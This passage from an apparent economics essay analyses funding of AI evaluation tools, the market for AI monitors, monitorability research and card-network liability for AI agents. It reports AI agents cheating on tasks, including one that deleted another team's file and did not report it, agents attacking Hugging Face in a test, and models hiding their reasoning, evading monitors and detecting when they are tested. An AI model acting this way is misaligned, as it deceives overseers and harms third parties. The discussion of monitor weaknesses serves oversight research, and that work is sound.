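Uncertainty about where attackers will strike, as well as free-riding, could explain why the money arrived late. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes a model by Rainer Böhme and Moore in which a single firm has many possible weak points and doesn't know which one attackers will find cheapest to exploit. It can be rational for the firm to protect few of them, wait for an attack and then fix what failed. Companies using thousands of free components face much the same uncertainty. If that is the main obstacle, identifying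 the most critical projects should bring in money, but if free-riding is, companies can know which projects are critical and still wait for someone else to pay.

Marquess's account suggests that free-riding mattered a good deal. Companies that sold products containing OpenSSL knew they depended on it, since they regularly asked its developers for free advice.

### Varian's three cases

How much protection a group ends up with depends on how its members' efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compared three possibilities. Firm i contributes effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit, and gains v_i if the system works. If F is the combined effort and P(F) the probability that the system works, the firm's expected payoff is:

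P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

- With total effort, F is the sum of everyone's effort. Testing software for bugs is an example.
- With the weakest link, F is the smallest effort anyone makes, as when one programmer's carelessness lets an attacker in.
- With the best shot, F is the largest single effort, as when one good security architect protects the whole system.

In the total-effort case, the firm with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the others do nothing. That firm stops at the level of spending that is best for itself, as in the Gordon-Loeb model.

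For example, suppose a system fails with probability 1/(1 + F), where F is the total effort spent on maintaining it. Each unit of effort costs 1, and each firm loses 100 if the system fails. A firm on its own contributes 9 units, which leaves a 10% risk. If 25 such firms share the system, they still contribute only 9 units between them, because a tenth unit would save each firm less than it cost. The best total for the group is 49 units, which would cut the risk to 2% and reduce the combined cost of effort and expected losses from 259 to 99. Similarly, as OpenSSL became more popular, maintaining it became more valuable to the world, but no single company gained much more reason to pay for it.

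In Varian's model, the best-shot case also ends with one firm contributing and the rest relying on it. The weakest-link case is different because any effort above the lowest level is wasted. Identical firms can reach the level that is best for the group, but they can also get stuck below it because no firm gains by raising its effort alone. If the firms differ, the one with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for all, and a larger group is more likely to include a very careless member.

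The legal remedy also varies by case. When security depends on total effort, Varian would fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply and set the fine equal to everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest link, he shows that courts generally need to set a standard of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable.

Open test suites mostly fit the total-effort case, since each added test or repaired bug makes the collection more useful. Incident databases do too, because every report adds something, although the firm that files a report also bears the embarrassment. Research on monitoring is closer to the best-shot case, because one good method can serve every developer able to copy it. But running the monitors can be a weakest-link problem. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test where OpenAI wasn't using its monitors.

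### Inspect and Petri

Inspect, a toolkit for building and running tests of AI models, is probably the closest thing in AI oversight to OpenSSL. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released it for free in May 2024, and more than 240 contributors have added code. According to AISI, other governments have adopted it, and METR built its own testing platform on top of it. Apollo Research, another group that tests frontier models, dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. British taxpayers fund AISI's share of the work, though users elsewhere also benefit from it.

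A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects ready-made tests. It had more than 70 about eight months after its launch, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and has more than 200 now. Its users include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. In autumn 2025 the nonprofit that ran it, Arcadia Impact, asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the programming time it needed to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly. Because of the shortage, some users also spent time separately checking tests they didn't trust.

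Arcadia then asked for and received $50,000 on Manifund, a site where individual grantmakers support small projects (Manifund, *Inspect Evals*, 2025). Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, contributed $10,000 from a grantmaking budget and wrote that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that someone larger should take over. They may well be right, but each of the five firms in the example could also say that a larger funder should pay.

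At least one other part of Inspect also depends on short-term grants. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a programmer who had already contributed to two of another nonprofit's packages asked for $10,000 to cover one more month.

In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting the code for new tests. Authors now host their own tests and the project lists them, because maintaining quality in a single package had become unsustainable, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Other large software projects have made the same change as they grew, so it doesn't necessarily mean the project lacks money. But authors now have to maintain their own tests, and Arcadia had presented the collection as an alternative to unmaintained research code. The nonprofit now in charge, Generality Labs, accepts changes only from contributors it has approved in advance (Generality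 Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*). Someone has to review what volunteers submit, so having more volunteers doesn't always get more useful work done.

Petri uses one AI model to put another through simulated situations and a third to score the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic had enough use for Petri to pay for it alone, much like the firm in Varian's model that does all the work. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. The announcement does not mention any accompanying funding.

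If these tools lost their funders, anyone could still use the code, but it would gradually become less reliable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for a model to detect that it was being tested. Newer models might recognise an old version as a test and behave well only for that reason. An update to a Hugging Face software library broke some tests in Inspect Evals, and Arcadia warned that such changes can also alter results without anyone noticing. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model but doesn't crash, nobody has a reason to repair the test.

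METR or Apollo would probably maintain Inspect if AISI withdrew, because their own work depends on it, though perhaps only the parts they use. Inspect Evals looks more fragile. But the main users of both projects are a few expert organisations that know one another, so they could agree to share the cost far more easily than OpenSSL's millions of users could.

### Research that rivals can copy

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout applies a similar argument to safety research. A developer must pay for a research project before knowing whether it will succeed. If it does, rivals can learn from the result without having helped pay for it. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and they are especially common for intangible things like algorithms. A developer that counts only its own gains will therefore turn down some research that would be worthwhile for the whole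 industry.

Trout thinks this affects some kinds of safety research more than others. Companies have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, because the refinements improve products they already sell. Exploratory work, such as finding ways to build systems with provable safety guarantees, is more likely to be underfunded. Trout "strongly" suspects such a shortfall but has no measurement of it. He supports public grants and suggests that an industry mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could also fund research. But he doubts that insurers would pay for speculative methods unrelated to their customers' current products.

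AI developers have pooled some money voluntarily. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropists in late 2023, has more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). That is nearly twice what the Core Infrastructure Initiative raised, but very little for companies of this size. Some of it also came from philanthropists.

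Developers already give safety tools away, which is the obvious reply to Trout. Besides Petri, Anthropic has released Bloom, which tests chosen behaviours in more depth, and the code for turning a model's internal activity into text. Such releases can improve a company's reputation and attract researchers who want to publish their work. They can also shape standards, and if regulators and rivals adopt a developer's test, the developer won't have to adapt to someone else's. Anthropic said it gave Petri away because an independent home would make Petri's results credible across the industry. That credibility also benefits Anthropic, since customers may give little weight to a good score on a test that the seller controls.

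These motives probably explain why AI has more free oversight tools than we would expect from the simple example. But they favour launching a tool over maintaining it. A new release brings attention and perhaps job applicants, while few people notice who fixed a broken test two years later. These motives also give a developer little reason to publish a test that makes its own models look worse than its rivals', or a monitor that attackers could study to evade it. Concern for reputation can even discourage companies from contributing to incident databases, because a full account of a failure embarrasses the company that files it and mostly helps others. Requiring companies to report incidents may work better than relying on goodwill.

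## Security products buyers could not test, and AI monitors

A firm that decides to pay for protection still has to pick a good product, and often it can't tell which one that is. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars, that this kind of ignorance can shrink a market until only the worst goods are left. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

Suppose five vendors sell AI monitors of different quality. The worst is worth $10,000 a year to a buyer and the best $50,000, and each costs its vendor 80% of that value to provide. If buyers could judge quality, all five vendors could sell at a profit. Because buyers can't, they offer the average value of the monitors on sale.

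| Round | Value of the monitors on sale | What buyers offer | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 to $50,000 | $30,000 | The two best, which cost $32,000 and $40,000 to supply |
| 2 | $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 | $20,000 | The best remaining, which costs $24,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 and $20,000 | $15,000 | The better one, which costs $16,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Nobody |

If each vendor had made one sale, those sales would together have created $30,000 of value over cost, but the one vendor left in the market creates only $2,000 with its sale. This loss can happen even when nobody lies and buyers in every round offer a fair average price for what they might get.

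### How well the argument fits security software

Anderson used Akerlof's argument to explain a common complaint among security specialists, that bad products drove out good ones even where vendors competed. He added that managers often knowingly buy mediocre products from big-name suppliers to protect their own jobs if something goes wrong. According to Moore and Anderson, vendors who can't charge more for quality spend their money on marketing instead of engineering.

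The owner of a good used car can keep it if the price is too low, but a software vendor that has already written a good program loses almost nothing by selling another copy cheaply. Low prices do their harm later, when the vendor decides whether the next version is worth six months of testing. We should therefore expect vendors to gradually neglect quality more than we expect good products to suddenly leave the market, and neglect is harder to measure.

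Akerlof also assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Ian Grigg argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that security vendors often don't, because they can't foresee every attack either. When neither buyers nor sellers know how good a product is, they tend to copy what everyone else does.

The evidence on buyers is more limited than the theory's popularity suggests. Moore and Anderson said only that the lemons model "appears to apply" to many security markets and offered no measurements. For *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), the research group Debate Security interviewed more than 100 people, including corporate security chiefs, vendors and regulators. About nine in ten described a breakdown in the relationship between buyers and vendors, and few buyers outside government used detailed independent assessments when choosing a product. These are the opinions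 of people who agreed to talk about the problem. Presumably, some of the buyers could have paid for better tests but chose not to.

Laboratory results are more convincing. In 2009 ICSA Labs, a testing company owned by Verizon, reviewed its 20 years of certifying security products. Only 4% had passed at the first attempt, and in 78% of the initial failures a core function didn't work as it should. Vendors had submitted the products voluntarily, so many probably expected to pass, which supports Grigg's argument. Most products that vendors fixed and resubmitted eventually passed, so vendors evidently could improve quality once somebody checked.

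Buyers of antivirus software have had more help evaluating products than buyers of most other security tools, because independent laboratories have published comparisons for decades, using large collections of real malicious files. Nobody has a comparable collection for testing AI monitors.

### Testing for rare failures

Before a company deploys an agent, there are no real examples of the harm its monitor is supposed to catch, so testers invent them. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers generated the attacks. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that the share of bad runs that went uncaught also differed between pairs of agents and monitors. A catch rate measured on one company's agent may therefore be a poor guide to the rate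 on another's.

Even with perfectly realistic examples, a buyer would need a great many. Suppose a monitor catches everything in n tests. If its true miss rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

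For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 tests and no misses, the buyer can't rule out a miss rate of 1%. A monitor with that miss rate would pass all 300 about one time in 20, and one that misses 0.5% of harmful actions would pass 22% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no misses. Variations on the same few attacks would provide less evidence, because a monitor that catches one will probably catch the others.

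If each test cost $100 to write and check, 3,000 tests would cost $300,000, which could easily be more than the price of the monitor. Fifty buyers who each ran their own tests would spend $15 million to learn what they could all have learned from one published study. Testing a monitor is therefore a public good, with the same funding problem as OpenSSL.

### False alarms and the cost of review

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the same false-positive rate Anthropic reported for its misuse monitor. Each day, staff will see nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

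The vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99% accurate, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, since it would be wrong about only ten actions in a million.

If checking an alarm takes three minutes, the company needs about 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour, the review costs about $25,000 a day, or $2,800 for each harmful action caught. Each reviewer would see a harmful action about once every seven working days, and might well have stopped checking carefully by then.

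Whether the company pays for full review depends on who bears the harm. If each harmful action costs the company $1,000 and outsiders $10,000, full review prevents $99,000 of harm a day but saves the company only $9,000, so the company would rather do without it.

The company might instead make the monitor less sensitive. If that reduced false alarms to 0.1% and the catch rate to 60%, review would cost about $2,500 a day and save the company $6,000, so the company would gladly pay for it. But when everyone's losses are counted, the more sensitive monitor is still better, with a net benefit of about $74,000 a day compared with $63,500 for the less sensitive one.

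Buyers' experience probably pushes vendors in the same direction. A customer notices 10,000 false alarms on the first day but may never hear about a miss, especially if it harmed somebody else. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to make monitors raise fewer alarms and a weaker one to make them catch more. This differs from Akerlof's market, where buyers cannot see quality at all, because buyers of monitors can see the false alarms that their own staff must handle.

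### What buyers can compare

On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* presented results from the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. The tests concern monitorability, or how well monitors can catch a given AI system when it does something wrong. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

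One such property is that models write down their reasoning when a problem is hard. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier reached only the six-minute level. Recent models were also better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed when researchers told them to, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

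These tests were deliberately demanding, and AISI has no figures for how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The simulation results exclude runs in which a model refused to take part. Claude Mythos 5.2, which AISI tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of its runs. But developers have seen similar trends. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

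AISI's findings mean that a monitor can become less effective even if it hasn't changed, so last year's test results may no longer apply once a deployer upgrades its agent. The findings are less helpful for choosing a product, because they compare AI models and don't rank the monitors on the market. Buyers also can't identify one of the models, which AISI lists only under a code name. If buyers test the agent themselves, its good behaviour may not carry over to normal work. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

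The other source allows more direct comparisons. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, publishes results for 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

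| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking near the top is much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching the rate for GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Gemini 4 Neon at the other.

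The table also weakens the case for buying from a well-known company. Two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A good score on one benchmark also doesn't predict a good score on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different benchmark, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

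Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the results, but buyers can't check whether the scenarios resemble their own work. According to Faisal, the company funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private evaluations. Firms paid by those they judge have a poor record in other industries. It isn't clear that many others will provide such comparisons for free. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators struggling with sharply rising computing costs while models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

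The tracker measures agents, so a deployer can use it to choose one that needs less monitoring, but it has no equivalent measurements of monitors. Published tests of monitors on the same agents and the same hidden examples would help buyers compare monitors far more, though the tests would need constant updating as the agents changed.

### Policing advertisements

One possible remedy is for regulators to punish vendors that exaggerate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, has brought cases over AI products marketed as detectors. One company, Workado, advertised that its tool could tell with 98% accuracy whether AI had written a text. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent testing. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI texts. Workado agreed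 to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and to notify its customers.

Evolv sold AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools and other public places. According to the FTC's November 2024 complaint, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. But they flagged laptops and water bottles, and in October 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

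The two cases probably made other vendors more careful, but they show how little this kind of enforcement can do. The Evolv case came two years after the stabbing. A first violation of the general ban on deception usually brings no fine, and Workado paid none. The errors were also relatively easy to prove, because a tester can know for certain that a person wrote an essay or that someone carried a knife through a scanner. Proving that an AI monitor misses 5% of harmful actions instead of the advertised 1% would be much harder, and a vendor could defend itself with honest results from tests that happened to suit its product.

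The market for monitors in the first example collapsed because buyers had no confidence in any vendor's claims, not because of false advertising. Even if the worst claims were removed, buyers still would not know which monitor was worth $50,000.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that Akerlof's process can run in reverse if sellers can prove their quality cheaply and cannot lie. The best vendor publishes its results because it would otherwise get only an average price. Buyers then assume that the vendors who haven't published are worse on average, which gives the second-best a reason to publish, and so on down to the worst. The FTC can penalize lying, but it can't make proof cheap, and proof is expensive when failures are rare and test cases are unrealistic.

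### Is checking becoming the scarce resource?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having people verify the result. They argue that the cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the need for human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore grows, and trustworthy verification becomes the scarce resource.

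Early AI products did well partly because their output was easy to check. Someone who asks for a picture can see in seconds whether it is any good. Longer and more consequential tasks increasingly fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. Firms may still deploy agents there because they keep the gains and spread the risk over everyone else. The company in the earlier example is in that position, since it would have to spend $25,000 a day on review to save itself $9,000.

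The supply of human checkers may shrink too. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI automates those simpler jobs first. Firms that stop hiring junior staff save money now but will have fewer experts later.

AI could also make checking cheaper. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that reads only the first one's alarms and passes on 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. Staff would receive about 200 false alarms and eight or nine true ones a day. Reviewing a day's alarms would take about ten hours instead of 500 and cost around $520, plus computing. The company would then want to pay for the review out of self-interest, even though most of the benefit would still go to outsiders.

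Some research supports this reply. *Monitoring monitorability*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, found that giving a weak monitor more computing time improves its oversight of a stronger agent. It also found that a smaller model working at higher effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing in total. A deployer that chose the smaller model for this reason would pay for all the extra computing but share the benefit with others.

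Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. The second monitor in the example reads only alarms, so it can't catch the harmful action that the first one missed. A second monitor that read everything might catch it. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% still get past, and the company has paid for a second monitor that adds no protection. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the company would have to run many tests with known answers.

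Tests with known answers are easier to produce for some kinds of misconduct than for others. Because people and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognising cheating, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, so that software can tell automatically whether an agent took one. Once such a task is built, running it again costs little more than the computing.

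Human time therefore limits verification less than Catalini and colleagues suggest when a machine can determine what happened. It matters more when a person has to judge whether an agent did what its user wanted, and AISI still has people review results for signs of cheating in all the capability evaluations it publishes. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat reliable reference data and verification infrastructure as public goods. For monitors, governments could sensibly start with a shared, regularly renewed collection of realistic test cases.

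## Card fraud: making the bank or the shop pay

Better tests would help buyers who want to protect themselves, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to protect strangers. Liability rules might, by making someone who could have prevented a loss pay for it. Bank cards are a good case for studying such rules because the rules for cards once differed sharply between two countries and later changed on a fixed date.

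### Cash machines in Britain and America

When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with saying that their machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Anderson and Moore report that British banks nevertheless "spent more on security and suffered more fraud" than American banks.

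In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls wondering for years why American banks spent less on security than British banks even though they bore more of the liability. In 2000 Varian suggested that the reason was moral hazard. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy and careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

Liability affected how well British banks spent their security budgets as well as how much they spent. The Gordon-Loeb model would predict that a firm with a smaller private loss spends less. But a bank that dismisses complaints also loses some of its best evidence about which spending works. If 50 customers report strange withdrawals from the same machine, a bank that owes them refunds will want to inspect it, while a bank that owes them nothing can ignore the complaints and keep buying equipment to stop some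 other kind of attack.

Anderson and Moore give no amounts, and the two countries' banks surely differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the extra fraud was due to liability. It is still a useful warning for AI, because a company could buy an expensive monitor and ignore complaints from people its agents had harmed. A rule that only required spending on monitors wouldn't prevent that.

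### A control that the bank won't buy

Liability can also determine whether a firm buys protection at all. Suppose a control costs a bank $30 and prevents $100 of expected fraud, but the bank bears only 20% of the loss. The bank would spend $30 to save $20, so it does not buy the control, and everyone together is $70 worse off. The bank would buy it if its share rose above 30%, so a rule would not have to make the bank bear the whole loss.

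Who else could prevent the fraud also matters. If shops bore the other $80 and could prevent the same fraud for $60, they would do so, but at twice the necessary cost. Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

Preventing fraud with chip cards required both the bank and the shop to act. The chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card nearly useless, but only if the shop's terminal reads the chip. Suppose the $30 consists of $10 for the bank to issue a chip card and $20 for the shop to install a terminal, and that the bank bears the whole $100 of fraud. The shop then has no reason to spend its $20, and without terminals the bank's $10 prevents no fraud.

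### The rule of October 2015

American card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for counterfeit fraud from 1 October 2015. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain that the bank that issued the card had generally paid for fraud in shops. (EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the chip standard.) Under the new rule, the answer depended on who had adopted chips:

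| Did the bank issue a chip card? | Could the shop read chips? | Who pays for counterfeit fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The bank |
| No | Yes | The bank |
| Yes | No | The shop |
| Yes | Yes | The bank |

This rule gave banks a reason to go first. In the example, once the bank spends $10 on the chip card, the $100 loss falls on the shop, which will then spend $20 to avoid it. Secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems had no such rule, so firms could keep waiting for one another.

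A rule can reduce the total cost and still leave one side worse off. In the example, the total falls from $100 to $30, but the shop's cost rises from nothing to $20 while the bank's falls from $100 to $10.

The networks enforced the change without a government order, using the chargeback process they already had for other disputes. When a cardholder reports a payment as fraudulent and the bank thinks the network's rules make the shop liable, the bank takes the money back through the company that processes the shop's payments. The shop can contest this with evidence, and neither side has to go to court.

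Adoption was fast once the rule took effect. The number of American locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). That was 80% of storefronts, up from 36% after the first year (Visa (2016)). Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

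Shops had a strong reason to upgrade. Hayashi and colleagues found that in the year after the change, shops lost more than $9 to fraud on every $10,000 of in-person sales that used the magnetic stripe and a signature, compared with about 2 cents on every $10,000 of chip sales. This difference probably had a substantial effect on the speed of adoption, although the networks had been preparing for chips since 2011 and some shops would have upgraded anyway.

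The change was also unfair to some shops that tried to comply. A new terminal had to be certified before it could process chip payments, and many small and medium-sized shops had to wait for certification. Until then they were liable for fraud even though they had bought the new terminals. In July 2016 Visa gave shops some relief by stopping banks from charging them for counterfeit payments under $25.

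Merchants sued, alleging that the networks had broken antitrust law by acting together to shift the losses. Visa and Mastercard agreed in October 2025 to pay $199.5 million, bringing the total with earlier settlements to $231.7 million (Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025)). According to Digital Transactions, the court has not decided whether the networks violated any law. Private rules can change quickly partly because the people who will pay under them don't have to agree to the change.

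### What happened to fraud

Visa reported that the dollar value of counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at shops that had completed the upgrade, and 62% lower across all American shops. The 62% is the better measure of success, because criminals could respond to an upgrade at one shop by using their counterfeit cards at another.

Debit card data are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the value of payments) in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back up to 9.1 by 2021. In Australia and France it was around 0.1. One possible reason is that criminals were putting copied data on cards and damaging the chips so that terminals would read the magnetic stripe. The rate on these networks fell again between 2021 and 2023 (Orrick (2026)). Visa's figures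 include credit cards and end in 2019, so both sets of figures could be accurate, but 87% is a poor guide to the lasting effect.

Fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on the same debit networks, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. Those networks didn't use PINs, and American credit cards mostly don't either, though many countries require a PIN with the chip. Visa had left liability for this kind of fraud unchanged, so firms often had no new reason to prevent it, as they did with counterfeiting.

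Fraud also moved online. From 2015 to 2016 the fraud rate for in-person card payments fell from 12.17 to 9.34 basis points, while the rate for remote payments rose from 15.45 to 18.71 (Federal Reserve (2018)). The overall rate was nearly flat. Fraudulent use of account numbers, which doesn't require a physical card, overtook counterfeiting and reached $3.46 billion in 2016.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, gives reason to doubt that chips simply pushed criminals onto the internet. On the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, the online fraud rate rose by 2.6 basis points in the two years before the change and by less than 2 in the two years after it. Many other countries had seen a surge in online fraud after adopting chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because fraud in shops was still fairly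 easy. The online rate has kept rising since, according to the Kansas City Fed's 2026 update, as quoted by Payments Dive.

### Four conditions

The chip rule worked as well as it did because card fraud met several conditions:

- Losses were frequent, so banks and shops could estimate them and see fairly soon whether a fix worked.
- The amount was known, because it was on the cardholder's statement.
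- Payment records identified a party that had a cheap fix. They showed which shop had taken the payment and whether its terminal had read a chip.
- A private rulebook assigned blame without a trial. Banks and shops had to accept it to use the network, and the payment processor could collect from the shop's account.

AI harms meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Harm | Frequent? | Known amount? | Identifiable party with a cheap fix? | Private rulebook? |
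|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promises a refund that the company doesn't offer | Probably | Yes | Yes, the company using the chatbot | Partly, if the customer paid by card |
| A shopping agent buys the wrong item | Not yet | Usually | Often the agent's provider | Partly |
| An agent deletes a business customer's records | Unclear | Rarely | The developer and the deployer may blame each other | Only their contracts, which often cap damages |
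| An agent breaks into a stranger's systems | Apparently rare | No | Sometimes, after an investigation | No |

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a passenger a $300 refund. The amount is clear, and the airline could use software to check every promised refund against its policy. If the airline can tell passengers that the chatbot's promises don't count, it is in much the same position as the British banks. Few people will sue over $300, and the airline may never learn how often the chatbot is wrong. Making it honour such promises up to a modest limit would give it a reason to find out. Chargebacks already cover some disputes about cancellations, so part of the process for handling these claims exists.

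The intrusion at Hugging Face fails most of these tests, although OpenAI could have taken a fairly cheap precaution by using the monitors it already had. Large AI and cloud companies could agree on fixed payments for intrusions by one another's agents, which would at least avoid arguments about the amount. But most potential victims would not be part of the agreement, so they would still depend on courts or the developer's goodwill.

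### When an AI agent pays

Purchases by AI agents are the most promising place for a similar rule. Card networks already handle many of them, and the sum in dispute is usually easy to establish. The main obstacle has been low volume. In April 2026 an American Express executive, Luke Gebb, said there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as transactions (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT pay by card after the user approves the purchase, launched only in November, for some American subscribers.

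If a criminal takes over an AI agent, existing rules on card fraud are a reasonable starting point. Deciding who pays is harder when a legitimate agent gets its instructions wrong. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Regulation E, the federal rule that protects debit card users, defines an unauthorised payment as one made by somebody without actual authority. The consumer gave the agent authority to buy a filter, so the rule may not require a refund. At the time of the analysis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which implements the rule, had not directly addressed the question.

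Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for contesting chargebacks, describes the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules. A registered agent provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. But the cardholder is responsible for whatever the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa can disqualify a provider, but it has set no special procedure for disputes and hasn't explained how banks should apply the rule when an agent ignores its instructions.

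Customers can still complain that goods were not as described, and the shop then pays unless it can show that the order matched the listing and the customer's instructions. If a customer alleges fraud in an online sale, the shop normally pays, but the bank usually does if the payment went through a network's authenticated agent programme. Shops may struggle to defend themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a shop can prove that a payment was properly authorised when an agent, not the cardholder, started it.

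No card-network rule makes the agent's provider pay, even though the provider is usually best placed to stop an agent from misreading instructions. The incentive problem is the same as in the $30 control example, except that the provider bears 0% of the loss instead of 20%. The provider may still act for fear of losing customers or Visa's approval. Even so, Visa's rule looks more like the old British treatment of cash-machine customers than the American one.

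Other networks had decided less, or something different:

- Mastercard's public rules still did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in spring 2026. The company relied on products such as Agent Pay, which ties a card credential to a registered agent.
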